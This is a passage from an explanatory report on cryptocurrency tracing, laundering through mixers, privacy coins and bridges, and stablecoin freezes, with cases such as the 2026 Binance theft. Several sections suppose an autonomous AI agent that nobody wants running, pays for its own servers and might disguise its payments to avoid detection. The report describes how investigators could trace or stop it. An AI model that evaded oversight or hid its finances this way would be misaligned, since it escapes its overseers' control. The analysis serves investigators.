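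5. Police serve a legal order on the exchange. It looks up the customer to whom it assigned C and hands over a name, an identity document and login records.

The name belongs to the account holder, who may have sold the account to the thief. The earlier steps can also fail, because several people can sign one transaction together to confuse analysts, a technique called coinjoin, and because analysts identify the change address by guessing how wallet software behaves.

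An ordinary Ethereum transfer has one sender and no change, so analysts look for other patterns. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to its main wallet, so two addresses that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (Victor, 2020) combined this pattern with two others and grouped 17.9 percent of the active addresses from Ethereum's first four years. Analysts also check who sent an address the first ether it used to pay fees.

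Ethereum accounts also mix money. If an account holding 30 honestly earned ETH receives 10 stolen ETH and then pays out 10, the payment contains 2.5 stolen ETH if the analyst divides the balance proportionally. It contains none if the analyst assumes the oldest money leaves first, and 10 if the analyst assumes the worst. Nothing in the ledger shows which rule is right, so two companies can read the same record correctly and still give the payment different risk scores.

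### How often the methods are wrong

Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, warned in 2008 that spending several units together reveals a common owner. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues applied this idea to the whole ledger in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services to identify some of the addresses these services used. They then grouped addresses that appeared to share an owner, which let them label well over a million more. The tracing company Elliptic was founded the same year, followed by Chainalysis in 2014 and TRM Labs in 2018.

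Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that their first rule for finding change was wrong 13 percent of the time. After they made an exception for a popular gambling site and waited a week before labeling an address, the estimate fell to 0.17 percent. A trail can involve many guesses. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten guesses in a row right is 25 percent at the higher error rate and 98 percent at the lower one.

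A few wrong links were enough to merge the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road into one giant cluster, so Meiklejohn and colleagues had to tighten the rule again. The 0.17 percent figure is an estimate, because they did not know who really owned the addresses. They counted a guess as wrong only when an address later stopped behaving like a change address, which would have missed other mistakes.

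*Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin* (Nick, 2015) tested the joint-spending rule on 37,585 wallets whose addresses a flaw in some wallet software had revealed. Starting from one address, the rule found an average of 68.59 percent of the wallet's addresses. The wallets belonged mostly to ordinary users, and a launderer who tries to avoid joint spending would be harder to follow.

*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2022) tested rules for identifying change outputs on transactions where later ledger activity had revealed which output was the change. A model that combined many signs did better than single rules, but it also needed safeguards to keep unrelated clusters from merging.

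### The Bitcoin Fog dispute

All these tests concern published rules, but tracing companies also use private rules and labels. A criminal case in Washington raised the question of how accurate those are. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog from 2011 to 2021. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools deposits to hide where withdrawals came from. The prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software.

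At a hearing in 2023, Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for Reactor's accuracy. Jonelle Still, an analyst at the rival company CipherTrace, wrote in a report for the defense that the attributions were unfit for use in court. The defense objected most to clustering based on a service's typical behavior, which rests on weaker logic than clustering based on joint spending and which outsiders could not check.

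Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024, and the jury convicted Sterlingov the next month. He received a sentence of 12 and a half years. Moss found the method reliable enough for a jury to weigh, which is a lower standard than a measured error rate. The conviction doesn't validate the software either, because prosecutors had other evidence, such as a payment for Bitcoin Fog's web address that they traced to accounts in Sterlingov's name. He maintains that he only used the service.

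### Tracing, attribution and recovery

Tracing means following coins from one address to another, and attribution means establishing who controls them. An investigator can do both and still be unable to recover the money, which takes either the private key or the help of someone with the power to block the coins. Four well-known cases had very different outcomes:

| Case | Amount taken | Time until the FBI or prosecutors named suspects | What gave control of the money | Result |
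|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | 75 bitcoin | 3 days | FBI had the private key | 85% of the bitcoin seized |
| Bitfinex, August 2016 | 119,754 bitcoin | 5½ years | Keys in a cloud storage account | About 79% of the bitcoin seized |
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | 5 days | Companies froze a small part | About 4% frozen by April 2025 |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | 2 to 3 days | Companies froze a large part | About 45% frozen |

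Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid a $4.4 million ransom in bitcoin to a criminal group called DarkSide. The FBI followed the payment on the ledger and a month later seized 63.7 bitcoin from an address whose private key it had obtained. It did not explain how it got the key. The price of bitcoin had fallen since the payment, and the seized coins were worth $2.3 million.

Ilya Lichtenstein, the Bitfinex thief, left most of the stolen coins untouched for years. Investigators traced a small part through a dark-web market to exchange accounts, some of them in his own name. They then obtained a warrant for his cloud storage, where a file listed about 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The stolen coins were worth about $71 million at the time of the theft, and those agents seized in February 2022 were worth $3.6 billion. Investigators identified Lichtenstein by tracing coins on the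 ledger, but the government could seize the coins only because he had kept the keys in a file that agents could decrypt.

In October 2025, the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* announced an even larger seizure, a forfeiture action against about $15 billion in bitcoin already in US custody. The 127,271 coins came from self-hosted wallets that the group's founder, Chen Zhi, had controlled, according to Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin*. A government can still seize funds from a self-hosted wallet if it obtains the keys.

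A final court judgment can also come long after a seizure. The Department of Justice (2026) announced in January that the government had completed its forfeiture of more than $400 million in assets tied to Helix, another mixer, almost six years after police arrested its operator.

Bybit had much less success. Hackers stole ether from the exchange on February 21, 2025, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, on February 26. On March 20 Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, reported that about 89 percent of the money was still traceable. A month later the traceable share had fallen to 69 percent, with 28 percent "gone dark" and 3.8 percent frozen. Investigators knew whom to blame and where most of the money was, but the hackers had the keys and were outside the reach of US courts.

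### The October 2026 losses

The security firm PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in thefts for October 2026, according to iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026). About 98 percent of that was stolen from Binance on October 29.

EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) gives the exchange's account. One engineer installed a tampered program in June, which exposed information about colleagues. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test containing malicious code. The attackers used the infected computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers, where they found a credential that let them deploy software. They then got Binance's signing service to approve the withdrawals. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports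 that Binance found no sign that they had copied a private key. The transfers took about 20 minutes.

Chainalysis and TRM Labs blamed North Korea for the Binance theft with high confidence by the next day. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI named TraderTraitor that weekend and published addresses. Attribution can be this fast partly because there are few plausible suspects. In *It’s always North Korea*, White (2026) recalls saying within hours, before the analysts had reported, that North Korea was "very likely" responsible, because it is behind almost every theft of this size. That is a sensible first guess, but it would be wrong in the rare case of a different thief. Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of 2026 hacking losses to North Korea, but this adds little support for the guess because the Binance theft probably makes up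 most of those losses.

The group blamed for the theft may no longer control the coins. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Analysts may therefore be tracking the launderers when they believe they are tracking North Korea.

According to Elliptic, the launderers moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds in the first days. At that rate, a list of suspect addresses would be missing about 3,500 new ones after a day. An exchange that checks an address only once could therefore approve it hours before the stolen money arrives.

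Greig (2026) explains in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the launderers also created worthless tokens to break the trail. Suppose one wallet sets up a liquidity pool with 1 ETH and a million worthless tokens. A second wallet buys 990,000 of the tokens for 99 stolen ETH, ignoring fees. The first wallet then closes the pool and takes out 100 ETH. The two wallets never paid each other, so software that follows only direct transfers loses the trail at the pool. An analyst can still link the wallets by checking who funded the pool and who traded in it.

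Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) gives Elliptic's figures as of November 20. Elliptic values the stolen assets at $6.43 billion, slightly more than Binance does. Of this, $2.85 billion had been frozen or seized and $2.35 billion was still at addresses linked to the theft. The other $1.2 billion or so had moved elsewhere, including 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, that had gone through coinjoins. Elliptic saw few signs that the thieves had turned much of the haul into cash, but a week later AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) cited researchers who said the launderers were getting closer to doing so.

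Little or none of the money had gone back to Binance. The Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen assets, but a judge normally has to decide who has a legitimate claim before anyone gets them (ABC News, *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*, 2026). One independent investigator counted $32 million as recovered, about 0.5 percent of the total, but even that was in a locked wallet pending a vote by the users who govern the Arbitrum network. Binance restored its customers' balances from its own money and emergency funds.

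### When no person is behind an address

In all these cases, investigators were trying to identify people. An AI agent that nobody wants to keep running has no personal identity to uncover, but its transactions still leave a trail to the companies and people it deals with.

Suppose such an agent pays $10 in USDC to the same address every Monday. An investigator could rent servers from several hosts, paying each in USDC, and may discover that one of the hosts uses that address. A legal order could then require that host to hand over the agent's account, its login records and a copy of its disk. If the private key is in an ordinary file, police can take the money, much as they did in the Bitfinex case. If the key is sealed in a TEE, they may be able to stop the agent but not take its money.

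Other payments can lead to the agent's suppliers and customers. A company that sells the agent access to a model may have logs of its requests, and customers can explain what they bought. Someone probably had to send the agent its first coins or put its first contract on the blockchain, so its oldest transactions may lead to whoever launched it, although that person may no longer be able to stop it.

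An agent with regular bills is easier to trace than a thief who can leave stolen coins untouched. The 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance had not moved by late November, so analysts got no new leads from them. An agent that has to pay for its server can't wait that long to spend. It can use a new address for each payment, but it has to fund each one, and the funding transfers connect the addresses unless the agent finds a way to hide those transfers.

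A court can also act without knowing who holds an address. Radar Digital reports that on November 18 Binance obtained a freezing order in Abu Dhabi that covers about 26,000 addresses and lets its lawyers give notice through the blockchain. An exchange that learns of the order has a legal reason to freeze coins from those addresses, but the notice does not stop a person or program with the private key from sending the coins elsewhere.

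### Telling agents from people

Investigators would first have to realize that they are dealing with an agent. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, judged that the Binance laundering was automated with human oversight and probably not the work of an AI agent. The regular timing is stronger evidence that the laundering was automated than that no agent was involved, because an agent can write a script and let it run.

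Researchers have had some success separating bots from people. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, collected 133 addresses run by people and 137 run by bots. Their best model classified 83 percent correctly.

That accuracy would be too low for searching a whole blockchain. If 100 of 10,000 addresses belonged to bots and the model misclassified 17 percent of each group, it would flag 83 bots and 1,683 people. Fewer than 5 percent of the flagged addresses would be bots. The model also detects bots in general, most of which are simple programs. Hodge's tests of x402 payments were meant to separate agents from scripts, but he had no set of known agents, so he could not measure how often the tests were wrong.

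Better models will need better training examples. Allen and colleagues find that AI tools for analyzing blockchains work best in controlled settings with ample training data. Public registries could supply examples of known agents, but registration is voluntary, and an agent evading detection will not register. It could also add random delays and vary its payments to look more like a person.

Marino and Juels want companies such as Chainalysis to extend their fraud detection to harmful behavior by agents. Much of that work may not require identifying agents, since software that detects pyramid schemes can flag a contract no matter who created it. To establish that an agent was responsible, investigators would usually need evidence from outside the ledger, such as the server logs that Alibaba's team compared with its firewall alerts.

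## Mixers, privacy coins and cross-chain bridges

Mixers, privacy coins and bridges can each break the trail between an agent's addresses, and many of them check nobody's identity.

| Tool | What it hides from people reading the ledger | What they can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer such as Tornado Cash | Which deposit paid for which withdrawal | The address, time and amount of every deposit and withdrawal |
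| Monero | The recipient, the amount, and which of 16 possible coins the sender spent | The time, the fee and the 16 candidates |
| Zcash, in shielded form | The sender, the recipient and the amount | The time, and the amounts that enter and leave shielded form |
| Bridge or swap service | Often only the connection between two ledgers | The payment in on one ledger and the payment out on the other |

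### Mixers and the anonymity set

The first mixers were businesses that took in a customer's coins and sent back other customers' coins, minus a fee. The operator knew who had received which coins and could keep records or steal the money. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running one such mixer, Bitcoin Fog, and found the disputed tracing evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

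Tornado Cash, which started on Ethereum in 2019, replaced the operator with smart contracts. Each contract is a pool that accepts a single fixed amount, such as 1 ETH or 100 ETH, so the size of a withdrawal does not point to a particular deposit. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe the process:

1. The user's software picks a secret number and computes a scrambled version of it, called a commitment.
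2. The user sends 1 ETH and the commitment to the pool, which adds the commitment to a public list of all deposits.
3. Later, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it knows the secret behind one of the listed commitments without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and sends 1 ETH to the address the user has chosen.

Sending ether to a new address to cover the network fee would create the link the user wants to avoid. An operator called a relayer can submit the withdrawal instead and keep a small part of it, such as 0.02 ETH.

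The deposits that could have paid for a given withdrawal are its anonymity set. If there are N of them and nothing distinguishes one from another, an observer has a 1/N chance of guessing the right one. With 1,000 deposits the chance is one in a thousand, and with only one deposit there is no privacy.

Users' habits usually improve the observer's odds. Béres, Seres and colleagues found in *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) that withdrawals from the 0.1 ETH pool had an average anonymity set of 400. If the observer assumes that the deposit came within a day of the withdrawal, the set shrinks to about 12, and the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.25 percent to about 8 percent. The assumption is wrong for users who wait longer than a day, whose deposits may not be in the smaller set.

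Cristodaro and colleagues tried to link deposits to some 416,000 withdrawals made on three blockchains up to August 2024. Their first rule flags withdrawals to an address that had also made a deposit, and their second flags direct payments between a depositing address and a withdrawing one. Together these rules linked 5.1 to 12.6 percent of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain. A third rule, which pairs each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal from the same pool, raised the total to 34.7 percent on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1 percent on BNB Smart Chain.

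The linked withdrawals were worth more than $2.3 billion, but the third rule is much weaker than the other two because the next withdrawal in a busy pool often belongs to somebody else. Cristodaro and colleagues also had no list of true deposit-withdrawal pairs to check against. Reused addresses alone account for over $1.1 billion on Ethereum, and some of those users may not have been trying to hide. Even with all three rules, about two-thirds of withdrawals on Ethereum remained unlinked.

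Regular use can also expose an agent, even if the cryptography works perfectly. Suppose an agent deposits from the same address every week and withdraws every week to pay its host, and an investigator has identified the payments to the host. If 100 addresses made deposits in the first week, there are 100 candidates. If each of the other 99 has an independent 20 percent chance of depositing in any later week, about 20 of them will still be candidates after the second week, 4 after the third and fewer than one after the fourth. The agent's address is then probably the only candidate left.

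### The Tornado Cash sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, but that was roughly the total that had passed through it, including legitimate funds. Elliptic estimated the criminal share at about $1.5 billion.

Nobody could switch the pools off, because the developers had given up their power to change them. They did so in 2020, in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court opinion that later decided the case.

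The sanctions nevertheless drove most users away. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. In the 100 ETH pool, weekly deposits fell by 16,300 ETH. The main website went offline, and some exchanges blocked money from the sanctioned addresses.

After an initial rush of withdrawals from Tornado Cash, every pool except the largest came to hold more ether than before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues take this as a sign that Tornado Cash could still provide privacy, though they note that fewer new addresses were using it. The balances probably overstate the privacy, because some deposits may belong to people who have lost the secret numbers needed to withdraw them, and a withdrawal is easier to match to a recent deposit when few people are using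 the pool.

Six users sued the Treasury with support from the crypto industry. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address. In November 2024 the appeals court ruled in their favor. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that code that nobody can own, change or control is not property, though it did not dispute the laundering. Willett cites an estimate that more than 65 percent of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency went through mixers in 2021, and he suggests that Congress might update the law.

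The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to the *Notice* (2025) it filed with the trial court. The removal covered the website and the contracts. It did not cover Roman Semenov, one of the three developers, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

### The trials of the developers

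The sanctions ruling did not settle whether the code's developers had committed a crime. A Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) traces $1.2 billion to 36 thefts and puts the total at $2.2 billion under a broader count. Almost $450 million was part of the $625 million that Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, stole from the game Axie Infinity in a single theft.

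Pertsev argued that the design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court answered that he had chosen the design and should have built in a way to intervene if he wanted one. His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares the case to prosecuting a car manufacturer over a getaway car. She also asks whether a developer should be responsible forever for code he can no longer change. That objection is serious for the pools themselves but weaker for the later work, because the court found that Pertsev kept improving Tornado Cash until his arrest while knowing that thieves used it.

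Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the court had not set a date, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for a hearing in 2027, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*. The fund campaigns for the industry and supports Pertsev's side.

In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, the third developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought to retry him on those two charges.

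Tornado Cash's pools have kept running. White reports that about 1,092 ETH ($1.87 million) from the Fusionist attack went into Tornado Cash in November 2026. In the same week, a thief stole $12 million from Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains. The thief converted the money to ether, which no issuer can freeze, and sent it to Tornado Cash.

### Monero

Mixers are an addition to a public ledger, whereas Monero, launched in 2014, hides the details of every payment. It combines three methods:

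- The sender's software derives a one-time "stealth" address from the recipient's published address, so two payments to the same person look unrelated.
- The sender's coin appears in a group of 16, called a ring, together with 15 decoys taken from earlier transactions. A signature proves that the sender owns one of the 16 without revealing which.
- Encryption conceals the amount, while a proof lets the network check that the sender has not created money.

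An observer guessing which coin is real has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. An anonymity set of 16 is small compared with a busy mixer's, but it applies to every payment, so tracing a coin back through three payments gives 16³, or 4,096, possible paths.

Monero's decoys were once less effective. Early users could choose to have no decoys, and Möser, Soska and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain*. A payment without decoys reveals which coin was spent, so that coin can be ruled out wherever it appears as a decoy. Ruling out one coin can expose another as the real one, and the researchers used this to trace about 62 percent of the early inputs that did have decoys. They also estimated that picking the newest coin in a ring would be right about 80 percent of the time. Monero has since made decoys compulsory and changed how it picks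 them, so these rates do not apply to current payments.

A large user can still weaken everyone else's privacy. In March 2024 a flood of small transactions hit Monero, and many of the resulting coins became decoys in other people's rings. Whoever created those coins could rule them out as the coin being spent. Rucknium, a pseudonymous Monero researcher, estimated that if one party was behind the flood, it would have had to choose among an average of 5.5 coins per ring instead of 16, raising its chance of a correct guess from 6 percent to about 18 percent.

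Monero also doesn't hide what happens before someone buys the coins or after they sell them. In 2024 Finnish police said they had followed an extortionist's money from bitcoin into Monero and out again, but they kept the method secret. They may have weakened the rings or matched amounts and times at the exchanges on either side.

### Zcash

Zcash, launched in 2016, makes privacy optional. Its transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's. For shielded transactions, the ledger contains a zero-knowledge proof in place of the sender, recipient and amount. Allen and colleagues explain that the proof shows a secret transaction was carried out correctly. Zcash needs no decoys, so in principle any earlier shielded coin could be the one the sender spent.

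Most of Zcash's known privacy weaknesses appear when coins move between its transparent and shielded forms, because the ledger shows those amounts. If someone shields 41.37 coins and 41.37 coins come out an hour later, an observer can guess that they are the same coins. Quesnelle (2017), in *On the Linkability of Zcash Transactions*, searched for such round trips and matched 31.5 percent of all coins ever shielded. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash*, found that miners and the project's founders produced much of the activity and followed recognizable patterns, such as moving about 250 coins at a time. Excluding the activity the researchers could explain shrank the overall anonymity set by 69.1 percent.

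Few people shielded their Zcash in those years, but by late 2025 about 5 million coins, 30 percent of the supply, were shielded. *Zcash hits record high of $1,600 as token’s privacy narrative strikes chord* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the price briefly passed $1,600 on September 23, 2026, after gaining 88 percent in a month, as the wider market rose and a new exchange-traded product opened in Europe. Investors can buy such a product without making a shielded payment, so the price is poor evidence of private use. At $1,600, those 5 million coins would be worth $8 billion, but a higher price does not increase the number of users among whom a payment can be hidden.

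### Exchanges that dropped privacy coins

Many exchanges have stopped trading these coins because they cannot check where a deposit came from. OKX announced at the end of 2023 that it would remove both Monero and Zcash. Binance dropped Monero in February 2024, and Kraken dropped it for customers in the European Economic Area later that year. Zcash has kept more of its listings, partly because users can pay from transparent addresses and share a "viewing key" that reveals their shielded payments. New EU rules will restrict both coins from July 2027.

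Delisting makes Monero harder to exchange for other money, though anyone can still hold or send it. Few hosts or model resellers accept it directly. An agent that earns USDC would have to buy Monero and later sell it, and those two trades are when an observer can see the amounts.

### Bridges and swap services

A bridge typically locks coins on one blockchain and issues copies on another. A swap service takes in one coin and pays out a different one from its own reserves. In both cases, software that reads only one ledger can't trace the funds past the service's address. Elliptic estimated in 2025 that criminals had moved more than $21.8 billion of illicit or high-risk funds through such services, three times its 2023 estimate.

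Analysts can often trace funds across a bridge easily, because many decentralized bridges record the destination address in the incoming transaction. The bridge's operators need that address to make the payment. After the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive reported that 72 percent of the stolen money, about $900 million, had gone through the swap network THORChain and that his team could trace it.

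If a service does not publish the destination, analysts compare amounts and times. Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2019), in *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers*, did this for the swap service ShapeShift, using 13 months of its published trades and eight blockchains. Suppose someone swaps 40 ETH for bitcoin when ether costs $2,000 and bitcoin $60,000. After a 0.5 percent fee, the payout should be about 1.327 bitcoin. If the service makes 200 other payouts in the next half hour, and 1 in 400 of its payouts is close enough to 1.327 to count as a match, the analyst should expect 0.5 false matches on average. For a more common amount, which 1 payout in 20 would match, the analyst should expect 10.

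Repeating the swap across several services adds false matches at each step, but each service is another possible source of records. In April 2025, German police shut down eXch, a swap service that Bybit's thieves had used, and seized more than eight terabytes of data and €34 million in cryptocurrency. Bridges are also risky places to put money. The Chainflip thief's transaction carried a valid signature from the service's key, even though signing requires 100 of its 150 validators.

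### How much money these tools can hide

The 1/N rule assumes that each user owns one deposit. If one user owns m of the N deposits in a pool, the chance that a randomly chosen withdrawal belongs to that user is m/N, which can be high when the user is moving a large sum.

Cristodaro and colleagues counted 36,274 deposits and 34,865 withdrawals in Tornado Cash's 100 ETH pool on Ethereum up to August 2024. That left 1,409 deposits in the pool, worth about $282 million at $2,000 per ether. Someone who added one deposit of $200,000 would own 1 of 1,410 deposits. A thief who added $200 million would own 1,000 of 2,409, so any withdrawal would have a 42 percent chance of being the thief's, even without other evidence. An exchange could reasonably put a hold on all money from the pool, which would drive away the honest users the thief needs for cover.

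The thief's deposits would also stand out. The pool received an average of about 150 deposits a week over its first five years or so, and 1,000 in a week would be more than six times that average. Depositing the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance would take about 31,700 deposits, nearly as many as the pool had received in its whole history.

Privacy coins are similarly limited by the size of their markets. In April 2025 a thief exchanged 3,520 stolen bitcoin, worth about $330 million, for Monero. The purchases helped push Monero's price up by as much as 50 percent within hours, which drew attention to the theft. Monero could still hide where the coins went next, but the thief had overpaid for them, and selling them quickly would push the price back down.

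Thieves can sometimes launder cryptocurrency even when investigators are watching. The Axie thieves put almost $450 million through Tornado Cash even though investigators knew what they were doing, and by September 2022 the authorities had recovered only about $30 million. A group beyond the reach of the courts can still spend money that everyone knows is stolen, as long as somebody will take it.

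The amounts would not identify an agent that spends $178 a week, because that is less than a single deposit in the 0.1 ETH pool, which held 3,647 unclaimed deposits in August 2024.

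## Who can freeze, block or reverse transactions

Only the holder of the private key can sign a payment, but other people run the token contract, the networks and the services that the payment depends on, and some of them can interfere.

| Who acts | What they can do | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own token at any address | Under an hour to never | Has no power over ether, bitcoin or other issuers' tokens |
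| DeFi website | Turn away an address | At once | Users can call the contract directly |
| Node provider | Refuse to pass on a transaction | At once | Users can switch providers |
| DeFi administrators | Pause a service or replace its code | Minutes to days | Some contracts have no administrator |
| Block builders and validators | Leave a transaction out of their own blocks | At once | Others can include it |
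| Operator of a network built on Ethereum | Delay transactions or halt the network | At once | Users can often force a transaction through within a day |
| Bridge signers | Stop transfers between blockchains | Minutes to hours | Cannot recall money that has already crossed |
| A blockchain's validators acting together | Halt the chain or move funds without the owner's signature | Hours to weeks | Need wide agreement |

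### The blacklist in a stablecoin contract

The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects every transfer of USDC to or from them. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes a "blocklister" role, which lets Circle add an address to the list by sending a transaction. The owner of a blocked address still has the private key and can still move any ether there. The freeze works the same way whether a person, an agent or a sealed processor holds the key.

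Tether's USDT contract has a similar function. On Ethereum, the contract checks only the sender, so tokens can still arrive at a frozen address and get stuck there, although DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* says that a freeze blocks both sending and receiving. Tether can also destroy a frozen balance and issue the same number of new tokens to a victim or a government. Circle's contract has no function for this, though Circle could add one by replacing the code.

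A freeze takes effect only when a block includes the issuer's transaction. Tether has required several of its signers to approve each freeze in public, so a holder who saw the first approval could move the money before the last one. Analysts estimated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million this way since 2017.

### Totals and delays

Tether has frozen far more than Circle. Tether reported in April 2026 that it had helped freeze more than $4.4 billion, working with over 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. By November the total had passed $7 billion, according to *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026). The Binance theft accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

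By early 2026, Circle had blacklisted about 372 addresses holding roughly $109 million, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. In October it froze more than seven times that amount in one evening, bringing its total to at least $930 million.

Those October freezes are also the best-documented test of speed. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a timetable based mainly on TRM Labs' data. The main theft began at 20:05 UTC:

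| Who acted | Time since 20:05 | What they froze |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 56 minutes | 971.1 million USDT, and about 1.77 billion in all by 00:30 |
| Circle | 59 minutes | 823 million USDC |
| Ripple | 1 hour 56 minutes | 40.5 million RLUSD, its dollar token |
| World Liberty Financial | 2 hours 5 minutes | 27.8 million USD1, its dollar token |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 4 hours 3 minutes | 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million |

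The first freeze in the table came only 37 minutes after the thieves' main sweep of funds into the wallet that Tether blocked. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts both the start of the theft and the first freezes about 15 minutes later than the table does, so its figures imply a similar delay.

Circle has responded much more slowly to other thefts. Hackers who robbed the trading service Drift in 2026 used Circle's own transfer system to move $232 million in USDC between blockchains over six hours during the US working day. MEXC reports that Circle froze none of it. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT lists 15 cases since 2022, totaling over $420 million, in which he says Circle acted slowly or not at all.

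Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told critics that the company freezes wallets "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts", Gizmodo reports. Tether also freezes wallets without a request, based on its own analysis of the blockchain, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*. In November, Tether, Chainalysis and the blockchain Tron set up a task force to freeze USDT linked to crime on Tron before anyone reports it. The task force has no verified results yet.

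Even a fast freeze misses money that has already left the address. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts $1.41 billion in 1,990 frozen USDT addresses, but 146 were empty when the freeze took effect and another 250 held less than $1,000. Money in a shared pool is also hard to freeze. The Binance thieves put 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending service on Tron. Tether could have blacklisted JustLend's address, but that would have locked up other customers' deposits too.

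### Freezes that hit the wrong people

In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One was actually a bridge contract that the DFINITY Foundation uses to bring ether to another blockchain. AMLBot argues that a manual check would have caught this, and that the tracing firm, Circle and the court all seem to have skipped it. Circle later unfroze five of the 16. Crypto News Australia's *Circle Faces Backlash After Allegedly Freezing Unrelated Crypto Wallets* reports that the Blockchain Association, an industry group, called on Circle to disclose more about how it makes these decisions.

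Outsiders can rarely check whether a freeze was justified. Of the 1,990 frozen USDT addresses, *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* matches 26 to the US sanctions list and another 121 to public court records. The other 93 percent have no public legal document explaining the freeze. Many of these may still be connected with crime, since 431 show a pattern typical of phishing, but their owners would have to ask Tether for the reason.

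Unlock Blockchain cites the security firm BlockSec, which found that Tether froze about $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses in 2025 and later destroyed $698 million of it. Tether eventually released only 3.6 percent of the addresses, which could mean that it makes few mistakes or that its freezes are hard to appeal, and the figures do not show which.

Victims may also wait years for their money. CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026) describes the case of Bittok, which lost $50 million in a 2020 hack. A Tether lawyer reportedly quoted a 20 percent fee for reissuing the frozen tokens to Bittok's buyer, and the tokens are still frozen.

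Issuers sometimes freeze an innocent party's wallet on purpose. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) notes that some of the wallets issuers froze that night did not belong to the hackers. World Liberty Financial, for example, froze the USD1 still in Binance's compromised wallet, which the thieves could otherwise have taken. *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) describes how issuers also freeze tokens for technical reasons, as Circle did when it stopped supporting USDC on the Flow blockchain.

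### Websites, node providers and administrators

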